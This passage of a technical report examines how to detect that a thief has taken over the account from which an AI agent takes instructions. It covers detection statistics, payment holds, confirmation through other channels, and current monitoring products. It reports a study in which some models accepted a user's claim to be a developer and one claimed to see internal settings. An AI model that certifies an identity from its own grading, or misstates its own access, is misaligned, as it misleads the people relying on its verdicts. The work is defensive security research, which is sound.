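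Itkin looked for an even shorter change, a made-up passage that lasts only about 11 tokens on average. The data were 2,700 answers, 943 of which include a hallucination. Even the best detector took about 11 tokens to react, so many alarms would come as the passage was ending. A measure that also counts missed cases gives a delay of 56 to 66 tokens.

### How much adding up helps

Several of these experiments compare a detector that accumulates evidence with one that doesn't. In Alshaalan and Rodrigues's test, accumulating evidence improved F1 more than changing the score did. An alarm on any single high-entropy token had an F1 of 0.70, while CUSUM on the same entropies had 0.82. With each token's surprise as the score, the figures were 0.73 and 0.87.

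Itkin found that improving the score sped up hallucination detection more than accumulating evidence across tokens did. A simple linear score, judged one token at a time, took 31 tokens to catch a hallucination. A better score without accumulation took 18, and adding accumulation reduced this to between 11 and 13. He attributes about a quarter of the total improvement to accumulation and most of the rest to the better score. Accumulation can also lose its benefit if the model is wrong. A CUSUM that assumed his 33 features were independent and normally distributed took 41 tokens, longer than the linear score without accumulation.

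The difference probably arises because the added text in an attack prompt continues to the end, whereas a hallucination often lasts only a few words. The phone experiment fits this explanation, since its intruders stayed and accumulation made the detector many times faster on the harder pictures.

In *SafeDream*, removing CUSUM raised the false-alarm rate from 7.9% to 13.8%, but also raised the share of attacks caught from 89% to 94% and made the alarm come 0.4 turns earlier. A stricter threshold on single turns might have had a similar effect to CUSUM. Yan and colleagues do not compare the two at the same false-alarm rate, so their result is weak evidence that accumulating scores across turns helps.

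### What carries over to instructions

| Study | What changes | Baseline | False alarms | Speed or accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schonlau and colleagues | Another user types the commands | Per person | 1–7% of 100-command blocks | 34–69% of blocks caught | Intruders were ordinary users |
| Fei and colleagues | Another reviewer writes | Within each account | 12–21% of accounts | 73–77% caught, with hindsight | Artificially joined accounts |
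| Perera and colleagues | An intruder holds the phone | Per person | 2%, unit unclear | 6–10 pictures on the harder data | Faces are far stronger evidence than text |
| Kumarage and colleagues | AI replaces a human writer | Within each timeline | Not reported | 82% dated exactly, with hindsight | Small, early language models |
| Fernandez | An agent's tool use drifts | Per agent | Not reported | 9–752 steps | Mostly simulated |
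| Dubey | An agent fails | Per deployment | 17% of healthy runs | 54% caught | Thresholds do not transfer |
| Yan and colleagues | A conversation turns harmful | Pooled | 7.9% of conversations | 1.1 turns before harm | Lead depends on the definition of harm |
| Alshaalan and Rodrigues | Attack text begins | System prompt | About a fifth of harmless prompts | F1 score of 0.82 | Half of the test prompts were attacks |
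| Itkin | Made-up content begins | Pooled | One per 100 tokens | 11–13 tokens when caught | Misses over two-thirds |

The false-alarm rates differ more than they appear to, because each study counts something different. If *SafeDream*'s 7.9% applied to conversations of five instructions, it would mean one false alarm per 63 instructions, or about 3,200 false alarms a day across the firm's 10,000 managers. The 1.3% in the reanalysis of Unix commands would mean 26 a day. Li's *Who Drifted* is one of the few studies that controlled false alarms over a stream that continues indefinitely.

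Detection delays also need converting, because observations arrive at different rates. The phone takes 20 pictures a minute, as many observations as the finance manager supplies in a working day. An answer of 120 tokens contains as many observations as six days of her instructions. A detector that reacts to a token-level change within one sentence may therefore have used as many observations as she supplies in several days. But one instruction can carry much more information than one token, especially if it names a new payee.

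The studies with personal baselines support the basic idea that a person's usual activity can be used to detect when someone else takes over, but they tested only sudden, complete changes. None included an intruder who shared the account with its owner, sent only a few instructions or deliberately imitated the owner. In studies that tested gradual change in agents, detection was slow or failed.

A proper trial would need a lot of ordinary data just to measure false alarms. To estimate an ARL of 10,000 to within about a third, a firm would have to observe about ten false alarms, which would take 100,000 instructions, or a year's worth from 20 managers. Confirming the ARL of four million, at which half of the firm's alarms would be real, would take about 40 million instructions, or 200 working days' worth from all 10,000 managers.

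## What to do when the alarm sounds

Most alarms are due to chance or to a legitimate change of work. At an ARL of 10,000, the firm could see more than 1,200 such alarms a month, against one takeover. Suppose an owner loses two hours of work if her account is suspended and one minute if she has to answer a question. Suspending every account with an alarm would take about 2,500 hours of owners' time a month, while asking every owner would take about 20. The firm should therefore usually respond to an alarm with a check rather than a suspension.

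A check can also be discreet. If the firm telephones the manager, a thief in her account doesn't learn that anyone has noticed him.

### Graded responses

The firm can match its response to the strength of the evidence and to the harm that the next instruction could do.

| Response | What happens | Cost if the principal is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The agent carries on, and the firm keeps the instruction and its score | Almost none |
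| Ask | The agent carries on while the firm asks the principal about recent requests | A minute or so |
| Hold | Irreversible actions wait for confirmation, and other work continues | Some payments go out late |
| Reduce authority | The agent works with lower limits, or only prepares drafts | The principal has to approve or finish the work |
| Suspend | The agent takes no instructions from the account | All work through the agent stops |

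*An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (Walusimbi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes a similar scale for bank accounts. The system gives each transaction and login session a risk score from 0 to 1. Below 0.30, it logs the event and updates the account's baseline. From 0.30, it requests further proof of identity and places a hold that the customer can lift. From 0.60, it places a firmer hold, blocks the session and alerts an analyst. From 0.85, it freezes the account.

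Two details of this system would be risky on an agent's account. If a thief's scores stayed below 0.30, his behavior would gradually become part of the baseline. For scores from 0.30 to 0.60, the system sends its alert to the banking app, where a thief who has taken over the session might see it first and try to lift the hold himself.

Walusimbi and Ssentongo tested the system on 3,470 simulated accounts over 90 days. Its F1 score was 0.787 for transactions overall, but only 0.064 for redirected payments, where the amount matches the customer's regular transfers and only the payee is new. Fixed rules scored zero on these. Although the data are simulated, the result is a reason to hold payments to a new payee even when nothing else looks wrong.

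### A low threshold for payments and a high one for everything else

The finance manager's firm could use one running sum with two thresholds. When the sum is 3 or more, software around the agent holds any payment to a bank account the manager has never paid before. At 9.2, a threshold that guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000, the software suspends access to the agent from the manager's user account. Between the two thresholds, the agent can still read, search and answer email.

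The scores below are the log-likelihood ratios for each kind of task, but payment scores also reflect whether the payee is new. If one in 50 of the manager's payments goes to a new payee, compared with half of a thief's, a payment to a new payee scores 2.7 and a payment to a familiar one scores −1.1. The sum starts at zero, and a thief sends all eight instructions.

| Instruction | Score | Sum | Result |
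|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer an email | −0.4 | 0 | Goes ahead |
| 2. Look up a ledger entry | 0.5 | 0.5 | Goes ahead |
| 3. Change a supplier's bank details | 2.2 | 2.7 | Goes ahead |
| 4. Pay that supplier | 2.7 | 5.4 | Payment waits |
| 5. Look up a ledger entry | 0.5 | 5.9 | Goes ahead |
| 6. Answer an email | −0.4 | 5.5 | Goes ahead |
| 7. Change another supplier's bank details | 2.2 | 7.7 | Goes ahead |
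| 8. Pay that supplier | 2.7 | 10.4 | Payment waits and access stops |

With only the upper threshold, the first payment would have gone out four instructions before the alarm. The lower threshold catches it because the software scores each instruction before the agent acts on it. The changes to bank details go ahead because the firm can reverse them as long as no money has moved.

A threshold of 3 would be far too low for suspending an account, since ordinary work often takes the sum that high. It is tolerable for holding payments to new payees because there are so few of them. The manager pays a new payee about four times in five weeks, and under this model roughly a quarter of those payments would be held, so she would have to confirm a legitimate payment about ten times a year.

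Reading can't be undone either, because a thief who has read a contract keeps what he learned. The firm still lets reading continue when the sum reaches 3, because reading makes up so much of ordinary work that interrupting it would be too disruptive. It could apply the lower threshold to a few kinds of access, such as exporting the whole supplier list.

### The first harmful instruction

Even the lower threshold can miss a theft. Suppose the thief changes the bank details and then sends three payments to familiar suppliers. The sum falls to zero, and the fraudulent payment then raises it only to 2.7, so the money goes out. The manager could accidentally cause the same thing by using the account between the change of bank details and the fraudulent payment.

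For the most damaging actions, the firm can ignore the sum and hold every instance. If it held every payment to a new payee, it would also hold the first fraudulent one, whatever came before it. Each manager would confirm about 40 payments a year instead of ten. Together the managers would answer about 1,600 questions a day, but investigators would see only the cases where a manager said no or didn't reply. If the bank sends payments overnight, a hold that the manager clears by the end of the afternoon causes no delay.

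The safest rule for ending a hold is that the firm releases the payment only when someone confirms it, and cancels it if nobody does. A fall in the sum shouldn't release the payment, because a thief could cause one by sending a few routine requests. The payment also shouldn't go through when a time limit expires, since the manager may be on a flight.

If the manager confirms the requests, the firm can reset the sum and update the baseline if her work has changed. If she denies them, the firm should suspend the account immediately, even if the sum is low.

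### Asking outside the account

The firm should confirm a suspect instruction through a channel that the account doesn't control, such as a call to a number in the personnel records. If the agent asks in the chat, "Did you request this payment?", an attacker using the account will say yes. Email is little better, because the attacker may have access to that too. Most of the attackers Shah and colleagues studied opened only email applications.

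The confirmation channel should also be older than the suspected takeover. In one attack from LEGION, a security test set, an intruder registers a new device for login approvals so that he keeps his access even after the owner changes her password. A confirmation sent to that device would go to him. The detector estimates when the change happened, so the firm can refuse any phone number or device added to the account after the estimated date.

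A one-time code is the easiest form of confirmation. The firm sends a short code to the manager's phone and she enters it, which takes a few seconds if she has the phone with her. Walusimbi and Ssentongo's system does this by text message or in the app for its two highest levels of risk. However, their list of threats includes SIM swapping, in which a criminal moves the victim's phone number to his own SIM card and receives her texts. A thief can also call the manager, pretend to be from the firm and ask her to read the code aloud. Naming the payee and the amount in the message helps her see what she is approving.

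Personalised challenge questions need no device but take more effort. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (Chan and Chan, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes questions and reference answers from a user's stored profile or recent activity. The system first splits the profile into segments, because models otherwise take too many questions from its beginning and end. The user answers in her own words. The model judges whether the answer is right, and the system separately measures how close its meaning is to that of the reference answer.

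This method accepted 99.5% of valid answers that didn't match the reference word for word, with a false-acceptance rate of 0.1%. Chan and Chan note that a strict similarity threshold requires users to recall answers more precisely, while a lenient one requires them to answer more questions. The rates measure how well the system grades answers, so a thief who can look the answers up could still pass. Someone inside the manager's account can read her recent activity, so the questions should come from records that the account can't access.

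Checking with the manager won't help, whatever the channel, if she sent the request herself because she was threatened or because a forged message fooled her. If the message was forged, a call to the supplier could still expose it.

### Why the agent should not decide who is asking

Questioning the sender may not be enough for the agent to decide whether to trust them. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) tested a similar case on ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2. A user claimed to have helped develop the model, and all five models declined to accept the claim from conversation alone.

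The user then asked each model to write ten questions that only a real developer could answer, and to grade the replies. Claude refused because it had nothing to check the replies against. ChatGPT wrote questions but said the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. After reading detailed technical answers that the researchers had prepared in advance from public documentation and engineering explanations, Qwen and Mistral declared the user verified. Llama also accepted the user, then claimed to see internal settings it had no evident way to see.

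The models that accepted the claim did not grant the user any new permissions. The danger comes when other software copies the verdict into the agent's memory, where a later step may treat "verified" as fact. Abbas and Xu propose that an identity record should include its issuer, reliability and expiry date, and that text written by a model should never be able to change it.

The study appears to rest on one staged conversation with each model, so it can't show how often such failures happen, but its argument doesn't depend on the rate. In Qwen's and Mistral's tests, the same model chose the questions, decided what counted as a good answer and announced the result, so the decision used no outside evidence. Chan and Chan's system at least compares answers with a stored record. Even with such a record, an agent questioning a thief who had taken over the manager's account would be in a weak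 position, because the thief could first ask the agent about the manager's suppliers.

### Narrowing authority as evidence weakens

The firm can also reduce what the agent may do, which is a step between holding single payments and suspending the account. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system called ACCA that continuously adjusts an agent's authority based on evidence that is valid and applies to present conditions. If a market crash creates conditions unlike those in which a firm tested its trading agent, ACCA might limit the agent to smaller positions, then to trades that a person approves, then to recommendations only. ACCA can restore authority when the evidence recovers, but never beyond a ceiling that the principal has set.

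ACCA also covers approved actions that are still waiting to be carried out. Each change of authority increases a version number. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under version 41 and queues it. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the version becomes 42. A checkpoint just before execution rejects the old approval, so the order needs a new one. The finance manager's firm needs a similar check because payments that a thief requested before the alarm may still be waiting to go out.

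Shajari's evidence mostly concerns the agent and its surroundings, such as a software update or a failed security control. A CUSUM on the principal's instructions could be one more input, but a low sum shouldn't be enough to restore authority, because the sum falls whenever a thief sends routine work. A thief who controls the principal's account might also raise the ceiling, so any increase should need confirmation from outside the account.

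Shajari tested ACCA only on controlled scenarios in a simulated trading system. The software narrowed and restored authority as designed and rejected outdated orders. No one has yet measured how much harm this would prevent, or how often it would restrict an agent needlessly.

### What the reviewer sees

A person will need to investigate some alarms, and probably has too many already. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts to security teams rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these alerts, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. The share of real alarms at the finance manager's firm would be far lower, which is another reason to let the principals answer the easy questions first.

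A reviewer needs more than the score. She should first see a list of the actions that the firm can still stop, because it determines how long she can take. She also needs the instructions given since the estimated date of the change, the tool calls that followed each one, the features that raised the sum, and the same features in an ordinary month. Finally, she needs to know about any travel or change of role that might explain the alarm.

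Many organisations couldn't assemble this. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that two in five have trouble reconstructing what their agents did. A reviewer who can't connect a payment to the instruction that caused it can't ask the principal a precise question.

AI investigators could do some of the work. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 74 attack scenarios planted in the records of two simulated companies. Each investigator received a short alert and searched logs of email, logins, files and network traffic. The records also contained harmless events that looked suspicious, such as logins from abroad by travelling employees.

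Two kinds of scenario involved insiders who stole data with valid credentials, which is close to a takeover that stays within permissions.

| Scenario | Attack events found | Expected conclusions reached |
|---|---|---|
| Employee downloads many files before resigning | 50–66% | 52–72% |
| Employee steals source code | 56–83% | 57–83% |
| Email fraud diverts invoices over several weeks | 37–76% | 38–75% |

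Across all scenarios, by contrast, the investigators found 89–97% of the attack events and reached 91–96% of the expected conclusions. Amouyal and colleagues explain that insider theft contains no single malicious event, so an investigator has to notice unusual volumes, places or hours, which the AI systems did not do reliably.

These percentages measure how much of a real attack the investigator reconstructed. Every scenario contained an attack, so the test can't show how often an AI would correctly dismiss a false alarm, which is what the firm would spend most of its time doing. The nearest figure is precision, which was 61–72%. This is the share of the addresses, domains and links listed by the investigators as signs of the attack that really were. A firm that blocked everything on such a list would block many innocent contacts.

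Amouyal and colleagues work for Legion Security, a company in this field, and ran most of their tests on GPT-5.5. Newer models have since surpassed it and may do better. For now, an AI could reasonably gather the evidence for a human reviewer, who would then decide whether to suspend someone's account.

### Principals whose work is irregular

A single threshold for everyone gives some principals many more false alarms than others. Suppose the firm scores all managers against the average for their role, with k = 0.5 and a threshold of 7.4. A manager whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 would have a false alarm about once in 10,000 instructions, or every two years. A colleague whose work is more varied, with the same average score but a standard deviation of 1.5, would have one about every 240 instructions, or every 12 working days, according to Siegmund's approximation.

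The firm can standardise each person's scores separately, which gives both managers the same number of false alarms but makes a takeover of the irregular account harder to detect. A takeover that would raise the first manager's average by one standard deviation would raise her colleague's by only two-thirds of one, and even a well-tuned detector would then need about 30 instructions instead of 15. Holding all payments to new payees on the irregular account would make up for some of that delay without suspending its owner more often.

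Long absences are another problem. In *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), a healthcare security leader describes authorised users who log in several times in three months and then not for six months or a year. A system that treats a return after a long gap as suspicious will flag people for doing their jobs. A CUSUM that counts instructions isn't affected by the gap unless the firm includes the time since the last instruction as a feature. Requiring a fresh login with a second proof of identity is probably a better response to a long absence than raising the score.

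Checks burden some people more than others. Chan and Chan point out that strict security questions are hardest on people with memory difficulties or a different first language. A firm should offer more than one way to confirm an instruction, and should compare how often different groups of staff face alarms and how long their instructions are held. It should also keep alarms out of performance reviews, since most of them aren't evidence about the principal's conduct.

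### What is available now

Most available products and guidance focus on monitoring the agent's behaviour. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises customers to learn a separate baseline for each agent. Its *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends using two to four weeks of data on measures such as tool choice and how often the agent asks for help. It calls for human review of unusual behaviour and immediate escalation of anything relevant to security, so that staff don't learn to ignore alerts. It also recommends updating the baseline regularly, which would let a patient intruder's behaviour become part of it.

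A second page, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, covers severe cases. The software first saves a copy of the agent's memory, sessions and pending operations, then revokes its credentials, then warns other systems that depend on it. AWS suggests that firms require several people to approve the agent's return and rehearse the procedure every quarter. If someone has taken over the principal's account, the firm would also have to end her own sessions and replace her tokens, because the attacker could otherwise keep using the account without the agent. Neither page gives error rates.

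Google's Agent Anomaly Detection uses simple statistical models to scan an agent's logs for outliers, then analyzes the flagged sessions further, down to single tool calls (Google Cloud, *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*). The logs must include the prompts, so the data include the principal's instructions, but the threats Google lists concern the agent, such as misusing tools or departing from its assigned role. The overview gives no error rates.

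The analysis in Google's agent security system runs separately from the agent's work to avoid slowing it down, so it can report a suspicious payment but can't hold it. Each finding comes with a severity level, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*). The product was in private preview in September 2026. Google was also working on letting customers define their own anomalies and test the definitions on past traffic. A firm could use this feature to watch for changes in a principal's habits.

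*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another Google feature, in which a second model judges each tool call against the customer's rules and can stop it before it runs. A thief who sends valid instructions breaks no rule, though, unless the customer has written one that covers this case, such as a rule that payments to new payees need confirmation.

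The survey evidence on how well such monitoring works comes from Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software. The company asked security professionals how well their organisations could establish and maintain baselines for AI agents. Nearly half answered "not at all effective", while about two in five chose "very" or "extremely effective". About 72% also said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software identities, a category that includes agents, than from people, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. The questions were about agents' behaviour rather than principals' instructions, and the answers are opinions, so the survey provides no false-alarm or detection rates.
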